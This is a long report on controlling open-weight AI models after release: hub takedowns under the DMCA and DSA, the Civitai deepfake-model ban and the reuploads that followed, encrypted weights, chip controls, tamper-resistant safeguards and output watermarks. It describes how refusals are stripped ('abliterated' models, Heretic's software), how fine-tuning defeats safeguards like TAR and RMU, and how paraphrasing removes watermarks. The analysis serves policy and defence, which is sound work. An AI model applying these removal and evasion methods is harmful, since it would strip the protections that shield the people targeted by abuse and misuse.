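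Hubs sometimes examine a claim more closely after they have removed the material. In October 2020, the American recording industry's trade association asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, under a separate DMCA rule against tools that break copy protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice that it did not break any such protection. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund, which smaller hubs can hardly afford, to defend developers against similar claims.

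The DMCA procedure covers only copyright, so a developer that relies on trade secret law has to persuade the hub by ordinary letter to remove the model. Writers and artists whose work was used to train a model may have a stronger copyright claim than the developer. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a model readily reproduces a memorised work, hosting the model could count as hosting the work. The writer or artist would then need to show only that the model contains a copy of something they plainly own, not that anyone owns the weights.

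### Notice and action in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone can notify a hosting service of any kind of illegal content. The notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate. Senders must normally also give their name and email address. The host must decide what to do and tell the sender its decision. If it restricts the content, it must give the uploader its reasons.

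In the EU, a host risks liability only if it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly. A notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A hub could reasonably say that a claim to own copyright in weights fails this test, so uncertainty about that copyright may hurt the developer earlier in the EU than in the US. A hub can act much more easily on a notice about a model openly built to make sexual images of children.

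An uploader who disagrees with a removal can complain to the platform and then go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. These appeal rules exempt small companies, and the DSA's heaviest duties, such as assessing risks to society, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale thought in 2023 that Hugging Face was probably below that threshold. The chipmaker Nvidia has since agreed to buy the company. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, although the DSA can also count visitors without accounts.

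Public officials use these channels too. In July 2026, France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Researchers had just shown that image editors on the site would undress a person in a photograph.

### Rules that hubs write for themselves

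A hub can also remove a model for breaking the hub's rules, without anyone having to prove ownership. Hugging Face had no suitable policy in June 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on over 130 million posts from an extremist message board. Kilcher had already let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the model available but disabling the features that let people try it in a browser. Staff then decided to block it completely because they could not find a licence or access control that would limit it to research.

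The policy that followed also banned content that violates an applicable licence, which led to some odd decisions. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice because a component's licence forbade political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Gorwa and Veale note that GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar Xi models worldwide in 2021, when the request relied on Chinese law.

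In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, but several copycats were still on the site in autumn 2023. Civitai, a hub for image models, started in late 2022 with almost no moderation and wrote detailed rules the next year. It banned sexual depictions of real people. But human moderators checked a model's new images only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor, which someone making sexual images of an ex-partner was unlikely to do.

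Gorwa and Veale distinguish between judging a model by its maker's intentions, by what people have done with it, and by what it could do. Intentions are the easiest for a hub to check because it can read the model's name and description, but uploaders can change both.

Hugging Face's current policy bans malicious code and sexual content made without consent. The company can delete content or suspend accounts, and uploaders can appeal, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of a database that tracks companies' terms. A version of the policy that ConductAtlas (2026) saved in August also lists "unranking", a milder measure that makes a model harder to find.

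It is hard to predict how Hugging Face applies these rules to models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the company hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" means that the model's refusals have been removed). A similar model by the same uploader, without "for offensive cyber" in its name, was still available in November. The name alone doesn't explain the decision, because Hugging Face also left up another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

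Uploaders can also gate a model on Hugging Face, so that people must accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. This helps a developer prove that a user agreed to the licence, and gives the developer a list of people to warn if it later finds a fault. But Gorwa and Veale found that hubs did not verify the details, which made the gate partly "friction theatre". Meta went further for Llama 2 in 2023 and gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. Even a strict gate controls only downloads from that page, and an uploader like B can post the model on another page without one.

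### Three removals and what came back

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no central host could delete the file. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests to both.

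GitHub removed 403 repositories, which made LLaMA harder to get there but did not affect the copies on BitTorrent. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023), but by then Meta could do little about the existing copies.

RunwayML, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its own page for the model from Hugging Face in 2024. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy on the same site with the same checksum as the original. A November 2025 capture of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page shows 2.36 million downloads for another copy, last updated in September 2024. A third, described in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still available in August 2026. The model's licence lets people redistribute it, and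 RunwayML did not cancel that permission by taking down its page.

The removal inconvenienced people. In July 2025, the user aki0327 got an error from RunwayML's old page and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Another user replied with the address of a copy, which was enough to get around the removal of a popular model that people could lawfully share.

Civitai's case is a harder test because the hub wanted to remove models that many users wanted to keep. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study of Civitai and Hugging Face, found almost 35,000 models for imitating particular people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.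 Payment companies had leverage that individual victims lacked, because they could threaten Civitai's income.

Civitai gave uploaders a short warning before deleting at least 50,000 models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the models there by July. Uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website matched each model's old name, address or checksum to its new location.

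About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore visibly reappeared within two months. The true share could be higher, because 404 Media could find only the copies listed on the website, and people may have stored others elsewhere. Even so, anyone who had not heard of the website would have had trouble finding the models.

The checksums that helped users find the copies could also have helped Hugging Face block them. A hub can compare each new upload with a list of files that another hub has banned, which takes almost no computation. This check would have caught the unaltered copies, but an uploader could evade it by changing one number in the file. Hugging Face did remove some models after journalists at the news site Transformer sent it links to them. A year later, many similar models remained and most of the uploaders still had accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts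 nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

### What cloud companies can see and refuse

A company that runs a model for customers can stop offering it, but a takedown on a hub doesn't force it to, because the company has its own copy of the weights. The developer has to contact each company separately. DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2025, about a year after RunwayML's own page disappeared.

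How much a provider can see depends on the service it sells. An inference provider runs the model and returns its answers, so it knows which model is running and can read the prompts. OctoML provided this service to Civitai, using servers rented from Amazon. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of the resulting images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML then added a filter.

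A company that only rents out servers normally sees much less. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they transfer, but by these measures a model writing malware can look much like one summarising contracts. Customers can encrypt their stored files, and some chips also encrypt data while a program runs, so the company can't read it. The company will usually need a tip, such as a developer's evidence that a customer's public service gives the expected answers to the developer's secret prompts. It can then ask the customer for an explanation or close the account under its terms of service.

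Hugging Face is also an inference provider, because it runs Spaces, demonstrations that people can use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, looked for safeguards in the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on their outputs, and none checked the prompts. Seven of the nine models behind the top image editors undressed an AI-generated woman in response to one simple request. The researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error. Of the 1,081 requests received in a week, 73% were sexual.

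Hugging Face reportedly replied that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan asked whether the company had tried either, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. A single filter for every Space may well be impractical, since each Space runs its author's own code. But the few Spaces that checked their images mostly used a free tool that comes with Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face could require image editors to include a similar tool.

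A cloud company's refusal of service has little effect on users of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the model runs on an ordinary gaming computer. But someone with a trillion-weight model may have to find another cloud company, perhaps in another country.

### Whom a removal stops

Casual users are the easiest to stop. Closing a free Space probably prevents much of their use, because many people who type a request into one would not install a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone a model without them.

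Companies respond to removals for other reasons. A business that loads a model automatically from a hub will notice when the page disappears, and its lawyers may not want it to switch to an anonymous copy. If the hub explains why it removed B's upload, Hospital C may learn that something is wrong with its model. If the hub shows only an error page, C's technicians could just as easily look for a mirror.

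After a model is removed, a determined user can still keep a private copy, use BitTorrent or make a new derivative. Meta's legal notice led the Heretic project to take down its own Llama derivatives, but Heretic's software for removing refusals is still available, and anyone with a copy of Llama can use it. Some Civitai users prepared for removals before the site's ban. Gorwa and Veale quote one who spent an hour in 2023 downloading celebrity models in case the site deleted them.

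Removal may also push people to places where nobody can watch them. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use from partly auditable services to hidden ones. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey covered workplace bans, not hub takedowns, but the hidden names on Hugging Face show that something similar can happen to models.

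Some people already share models privately for ordinary reasons. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make image models, and six listed private Discord servers as the only place they shared them. Most were making things like anime characters. The sample is too small to show how common private sharing is, but it suggests that some models are outside a hub's rules from the start.

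Gomes would prefer to keep the weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them, but also considers combining restrictions with supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. These alternatives would keep more users where someone can audit them, although those who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Supervised access seems sensible for a security researcher who needs a model that doesn't refuse requests, because a provider could check the researcher's identity and keep records. It doesn't help with models for making sexual images of real people without their consent, since no provider should offer a supervised version. Pushing the use of those models into private chat groups makes it harder to investigate, but also keeps the models from people who would have used them only because they were easy to get.

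## Locks and safeguards that travel with the weights

No hub or cloud company can delete a model from someone's own computer, but the developer could have prepared the model before release. It could have encrypted the weights so that only approved customers could run them. It could also have trained the model to give little help with certain harmful tasks, whoever ran it.

### Encrypted weights and protected hardware

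Encryption alone gives the developer little control, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. A customer who gets the key could decrypt the file once, save the result and share it. The developer therefore needs to decrypt the weights somewhere the customer cannot see them. Many recent processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read.

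A typical design has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The customer's machine loads the developer's approved software into the TEE.
3. The processor calculates a checksum of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature, the checksum and the customer's account, then sends the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can open.
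5. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answers.

The developer holds the key, or pays a cloud company to hold it. To revoke a customer's access, the developer tells the server to stop sending the key. The customer then cannot start the model again, but a session already running continues unless the approved software has to check in regularly. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature is the only evidence that the TEE is genuine.

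The developer loses control once someone extracts the decrypted weights from the TEE. The extracted file needs no key, so revoking the key has no effect. Extraction may require a flaw in the chip that few people could exploit, but one capable team could extract the weights and post them for everyone else. Encryption also doesn't protect against a thief who takes the weights from the developer's servers before they are encrypted, as the engineer in the earlier example might.

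Parts of this technology are in use, but they work best for small models. Gomes cites a test in which a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights produced about 26 tokens a second in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors in the same test. Nvidia has added similar protection to some of its GPUs, but Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had demonstrated, at the scale of a leading model, encrypted weights with keys managed on the GPU.

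### Licence servers and expiring keys

A licence server is a simpler method that sellers of commercial software have used for decades. The program must get permission from the developer's server each time it starts, or it stores a permit that expires after, say, 30 days. The developer holds the key that signs the permits and revokes access by not renewing them.

A short permit lets the developer cut off a customer quickly, but honest customers lose the model if the server fails. A long permit suits a hospital with an unreliable connection, but a customer the developer has cut off can keep using the model until the permit expires, and might try to delay that by setting the computer's clock back. Gomes describes a research system called Keyfort that gives a TEE its own secure clock and stops users from restoring an earlier saved state.

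Without protected hardware, the permit check is just software separate from an ordinary weights file, so the holder can run the same weights with a different program that has no permit check. A licence server used this way mainly controls customers who would have obeyed the licence anyway.

### Models with a missing part

The developer can also keep part of the model. In a split deployment, the customer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The two computers exchange intermediate results for every fragment of text, which slows the model down. The developer can cut a customer off at once by refusing to run the layers it kept.

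Withholding some of a model's layers works only until someone makes a good enough replacement for them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion, and that researchers do not yet understand how much harder this becomes as the developer withholds more. Withholding more layers probably helps, but it also makes the arrangement more like ordinary hosted access.

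Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid the main weakness of TEEs. The developer could release an encrypted model and keep the only key for putting questions into a form the model can process. The customer's machine would then never hold usable weights. But current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the model Willison ran on a laptop has hundreds of times as many.

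Casper and colleagues do not count split, hardware-locked or homomorphically encrypted models as open-weight releases, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They suggest using such models as stages before a full release. A developer that keeps the lock permanently gives up much of what makes open weights useful to researchers and to companies like A.

### Controls built into chips

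Some proposals would restrict the chip instead of the file. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check that the chip's work followed a set of rules. The design leaves open whether the chip's owner, a government or a group of states voting together would control and update the rules.

A regulator could also issue each chip an expiring licence, which the chip could check without an internet connection. If the regulator did not renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop. This could work on smuggled chips too, unlike a paper export licence. Gomes notes that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in under eight months. But revoking a chip's licence would also stop lawful work on it, so Gomes would at first only restrict a chip that misses a compliance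 check, not shut it down.

Controls built into chips could in principle affect ordinary copies that are already circulating, because they do not depend on how the developer prepared the file. The chip would need a rule that recognised the model or limited all unregistered work, and such a rule could easily restrict harmless uses. It would not affect older chips, which will keep working for years, or models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

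FlexHEG is still a proposal, and its designers accept that early versions may have to choose between stronger security and more sophisticated rules. Gomes, who supports chip-level controls, thinks adoption is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Nvidia designs most leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so their cooperation would help a lot, but neither has much reason to volunteer.

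### When the law backs a lock

The DMCA forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools to do so. The recording industry relied on this rule in its complaint about youtube-dl. Encryption fits the rule well because the statute expressly lists decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority as a form of bypassing. A successful claimant can recover between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving loss, and breaking the rule deliberately for profit is a crime.

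The developer may not own copyright in the weights, which is also a problem for licences. It could encrypt them together with software that it does own, but a court might decide that the lock's real purpose was to protect the weights. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker used an electronic check to block rival toner cartridges. The Sixth Circuit refused to treat this as access control over the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program without passing the check. A defendant could make a similar argument if the same weights were already available unencrypted.

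American courts also disagree on whether bypassing a lock is unlawful when it does not lead to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door remotes, the Federal Circuit required a connection with infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about a bot that played *World of Warcraft*. It held the bot's maker liable for helping players evade bot-detection software, even though using the bot infringed no copyright. A developer in California may therefore have a better claim against someone who bypasses its lock than against someone who violates its acceptable use policy.

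European Union law also protects locks on copyrighted works, so the question of who owns the weights comes up there too. For computer programs, the EU has a narrower rule against distributing circumvention tools or holding them for commercial purposes.

These rules do little to help the developer against Hospital C if somebody else decrypted the file, since C has not bypassed anything. They probably do not cover the removal of a model's refusals either, because a refusal limits what the model will say but does not stop anyone from opening or copying the weights. Encryption may help the developer more through trade secret law, because the weights can stay secret even if thousands of people have the encrypted file.

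### Training a model to resist tampering

If a holder can run and change the weights, the developer has to rely on safeguards inside the model. Late in training, after a model has learned how to answer dangerous requests, developers usually teach it to refuse them. Further training can remove the refusals but leave the knowledge intact. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. One common method, RMU, changes a trained model so that text on a forbidden subject produces meaningless internal signals, while other text produces the usual ones.

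*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The original model correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions, and RMU reduced this to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers imitated an attacker by training the model further, its average score rose back to 64.9%. RMU had hidden most of the knowledge or made it slightly harder to use, but had not removed it.

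Their own method, TAR, prepares the model for such attacks. It repeatedly simulates a short attack of 64 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. It then measures how well the safeguard held and changes the original weights so that it would hold better next time. The training tries to minimise:

total loss = *a* × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of general ability)

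For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1. Their results depended heavily on how they defined "failure". When they tried to maximize the attacker's error, the model learned to obstruct the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attack then recovered. They got better results by making the model as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden subject.

With TAR, the average biosecurity score after 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps long, was 35.2%. But the model's score on general questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a developer that wants people to use its model. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After the attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

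In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, another method, using their developers' published models and code. They ran each attack five times with the training examples in a different random order. That change alone made both defences fail in some runs, and in its worst runs the RepNoise model was about as harmful as one with no defence. TAR's developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but they claim only hundreds in a later version of their paper. Casper and colleagues also put the best resistance found in outside tests at several hundred steps.

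Qi and colleagues compare these claims to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it cannot be opened. A developer could likewise state which attacks it tested its safeguards against, and for how long.

Newer defences have not done much better. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and found that current defences of this type mostly failed. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models and ran the attacks for longer than the original tests had. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks made the model less capable as well as more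 harmful.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove text on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In the full version, a small AI classifier then selected which flagged documents to exclude, using less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

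The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on biosecurity questions. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training did. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues had added to another model after training. This matters for companies like A, which may weaken a safeguard by accident.

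O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their longest tests took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which a small company could easily rent. They think good training data may be harder to get, and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their biosecurity texts and questions came from a collection that also covered chemical security and cybersecurity and had cost over $200,000 to make. The cost of data would deter an individual more than a state, and would deter no one if somebody shared a suitable dataset or an already retrained model.

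Several studies from 2026 tried to improve on filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. These figures measure what the model knew at release, not how much work it would take to teach it medicine afterwards.

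In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that work directly. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then had to train on to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

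| Number of weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model. The token counts are also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer expert questions. At the end of a longer test, the largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone,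 but no worse than the one with token filtering.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtering makes tampering harder at all. They show mathematically that two models can contain the same information and still relearn a subject at very different speeds. In one example they construct, a model with no information about a task learns it in a single step. So a model's lack of knowledge at release doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore that knowledge.

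Rosati and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 steps of training on biosecurity questions, the filtered model got 58.5% of those questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Under different test conditions, the filtered model reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. That conclusion seems too strong for three short runs per model, especially since the filtered model still scored lower on questions it had not trained on (54% against 60%). But their result does show that a model that withstood a given number of training steps in one test may withstand fewer in another.

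*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering training data had a partly lasting effect on models that work with proteins instead of language. Leaving out data on viruses made a model worse at predicting laboratory results for viral proteins. Later training on a mixture of viral and other data closed about half of the gap, and training on all the withheld data closed it completely.

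Filtering also works better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. A model does not need rare facts to write an abusive message, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make a model harder to misuse. Filtering is difficult for cybersecurity because a model needs much of the same knowledge to defend a network as to attack one.

### Supplying the missing knowledge at run time

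A filtered model can still use facts it never saw in training if a user pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed particular facts but left intact the general ability to understand a text and answer questions about it.

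An additional safeguard that disrupted how the model processed biological text made it worse at using such passages. But none of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. A developer hosting the model could screen the passages or block the search tool, whereas someone running their own copy can choose what to give it.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This argument is good when a single page contains the answer, but weaker when the task requires combining many papers or noticing an error in a procedure. A model that already knows the field may also be better at deciding what to search for, as human experts are. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

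Developers could also use this weakness by releasing a filtered model to everyone and giving vetted researchers access to a separate database on the restricted subject. Tse and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the developer trains certain abilities into a separate module and leaves it out of the public release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. The developer would still have to protect the database or module, because anyone who copied it could use it with the public model.

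### Why these choices cannot wait

A developer has to filter the data before it trains the model, and has to encrypt the weights or build output watermarks into them before release. If it later discovers that a published model contains dangerous knowledge, it can train a filtered successor or encrypt the next version, but people can keep using the old one.

The attacker has the advantage of acting second. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer chooses its defence once, while an attacker can study the released model and then decide how long to train it. The developer can prepare by testing its defence against longer and more varied attacks before release.

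If the developer in the earlier example had filtered its training data, the copies held by Company A, user B and Hospital C would all have started without the dangerous knowledge, even though B had deleted the licence and C had never heard of the developer. If the developer had released only encrypted weights, B would probably have had nothing usable to upload. Because it released an ordinary file, it cannot now add either protection to those copies.

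## Watermarks in what a copied model produces

A developer that has released an ordinary weights file may still be able to recognise what people make with it. An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text, images or sound that a model generates, so an investigator can look for it in an email or a news article without knowing who ran the model. The European Union and California now require some companies to mark AI-generated content, but anyone who has the weights can often avoid the mark.

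### How a text watermark works

Once a language model has calculated a probability for every token in its vocabulary, separate software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A well-known watermark from 2023, which researchers call KGW, changes how that software picks:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The split looks random and changes from one token to the next, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
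2. The software raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens and then picks one token at random, as usual.
3. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to rebuild every split and counts the favoured tokens.

Suppose the text has *T* tokens, *g* of them favoured, and the favoured part is a share *γ* of the vocabulary. The detector calculates:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

An unmarked text should contain about *γT* favoured tokens by chance, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that. If *T* is 200 and *γ* is 0.5, chance gives about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured tokens has a *z* of about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high, assuming that whether each token is favoured is independent of the others. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed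 detector counts each repeated pair of tokens only once.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 65% of the tokens are favoured, as in the example above, but the text has only 50 tokens, *z* is about 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least that high.

The mark is also weak where one token is much more likely than the others. A typical setting multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token by about 7.4. That raises the favoured tokens' combined probability from 25% to 71%, but from 1% to only 7%. Code and familiar quotations therefore carry less of the signal than a story.

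Rewriting also removes much of the watermark, because the new words are ones the watermark favours only by chance. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested SynthID, Google's sampling watermark, on texts of 200 tokens. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 98.6% of marked ones. It caught 57.6% after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the texts lightly and 7.4% after heavier rewriting.

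### Why a copy usually lacks the mark

KGW and SynthID change how software picks tokens, not the model's weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who has the weights can pick tokens directly from the model's original probabilities, without having to find the watermark or even know about it. If Hospital C's technicians run the model with a popular program for running models, its output will have no watermark. The developer can publish its own watermarking software with the weights, but nobody has to use it.

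A watermark that survives a change of software has to be in the probabilities the model computes, and therefore in its weights. A developer can put it there by distillation, applying KGW to one model and training the model it plans to release to imitate the altered probabilities. The released model then favours the same tokens without special software, and the ordinary KGW detector still works.

Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps those numbers as the key. To check a text, the detector calculates how a small change to each of those weights would affect the text's probability under the original model. If the changes that make the text more likely match the secret numbers more closely than expected by chance, the text probably came from the marked model. A third method, Unremovable, adds a component that common language models don't have, so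 someone with a copy can simply switch it off.

### How long a trained mark lasts

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, changed the weights in ways ordinary users do, and generated 100 texts from each version. The table shows how many of these texts two of the detectors identified as watermarked when set to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled KGW | GaussMark |
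|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so they also preserve the mark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model to imitate writing that doesn't carry the mark. The mathematics result looks better partly because Gloaguen and colleagues tested the model on general text, and the mark was considerably weaker in mathematical writing. If Company A fine-tunes on medical notes, the mark will probably fade first in medical text, which is what Hospital C wants the model for.

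*MarkTune* starts with GaussMark, then trains the model further, rewarding it for text that the detector scores highly. To protect quality, it also keeps the model close to human writing or to a stronger model. On Llama 2 7B, this raised detection from 71.2% to 98.2% at a 1% false positive rate. Text quality fell only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how surprising another model finds the text (lower is usually better), was 6.75, compared with 6.55 without a watermark and 8.14 with a strong version of KGW. Zhao and colleagues report that the mark stayed substantially detectable after 1,500 steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The mark fades about as fast as the older ones but is easier to detect at the start.

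In the same study, a model also inherited the mark through distillation: an unmarked model trained on the marked model's probabilities picked up most of the signal. This could help a developer whose rival has distilled its model, since comparing weights can't reveal distillation. But the two models in the study had the same architecture, and a rival using a hosted service often sees only the answers, not the full probabilities.

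Several 2026 studies made trained marks more durable, with mixed results. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts the mark in selected "experts", sections of some large models that each handle only part of the text. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on web text, its detector recognised 60.4% of texts from one model and 65.5% from another, at a 1% false positive rate. The rates were 17–19% for distilled KGW and 37–39% for a version of GaussMark. Most of the loss came in the first 500 steps.

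*OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its watermark on Llama 2 7B also outlasted several older ones during fine-tuning, although all of them weakened. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested OpenStamp on that model and on Mistral 7B. They still detected 85.6–94.8% of texts after compression or after removing 30% of the weights. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, detection fell to 28.8% on Llama 2 and 11.6% on Mistral. None of the 500 unmarked texts per model was falsely flagged, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

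The results of these studies aren't directly comparable, because a training step can change a model a lot or very little depending on the settings. Still, 500 steps is a small job for a company like A, and A could damage the watermark this much without intending to.

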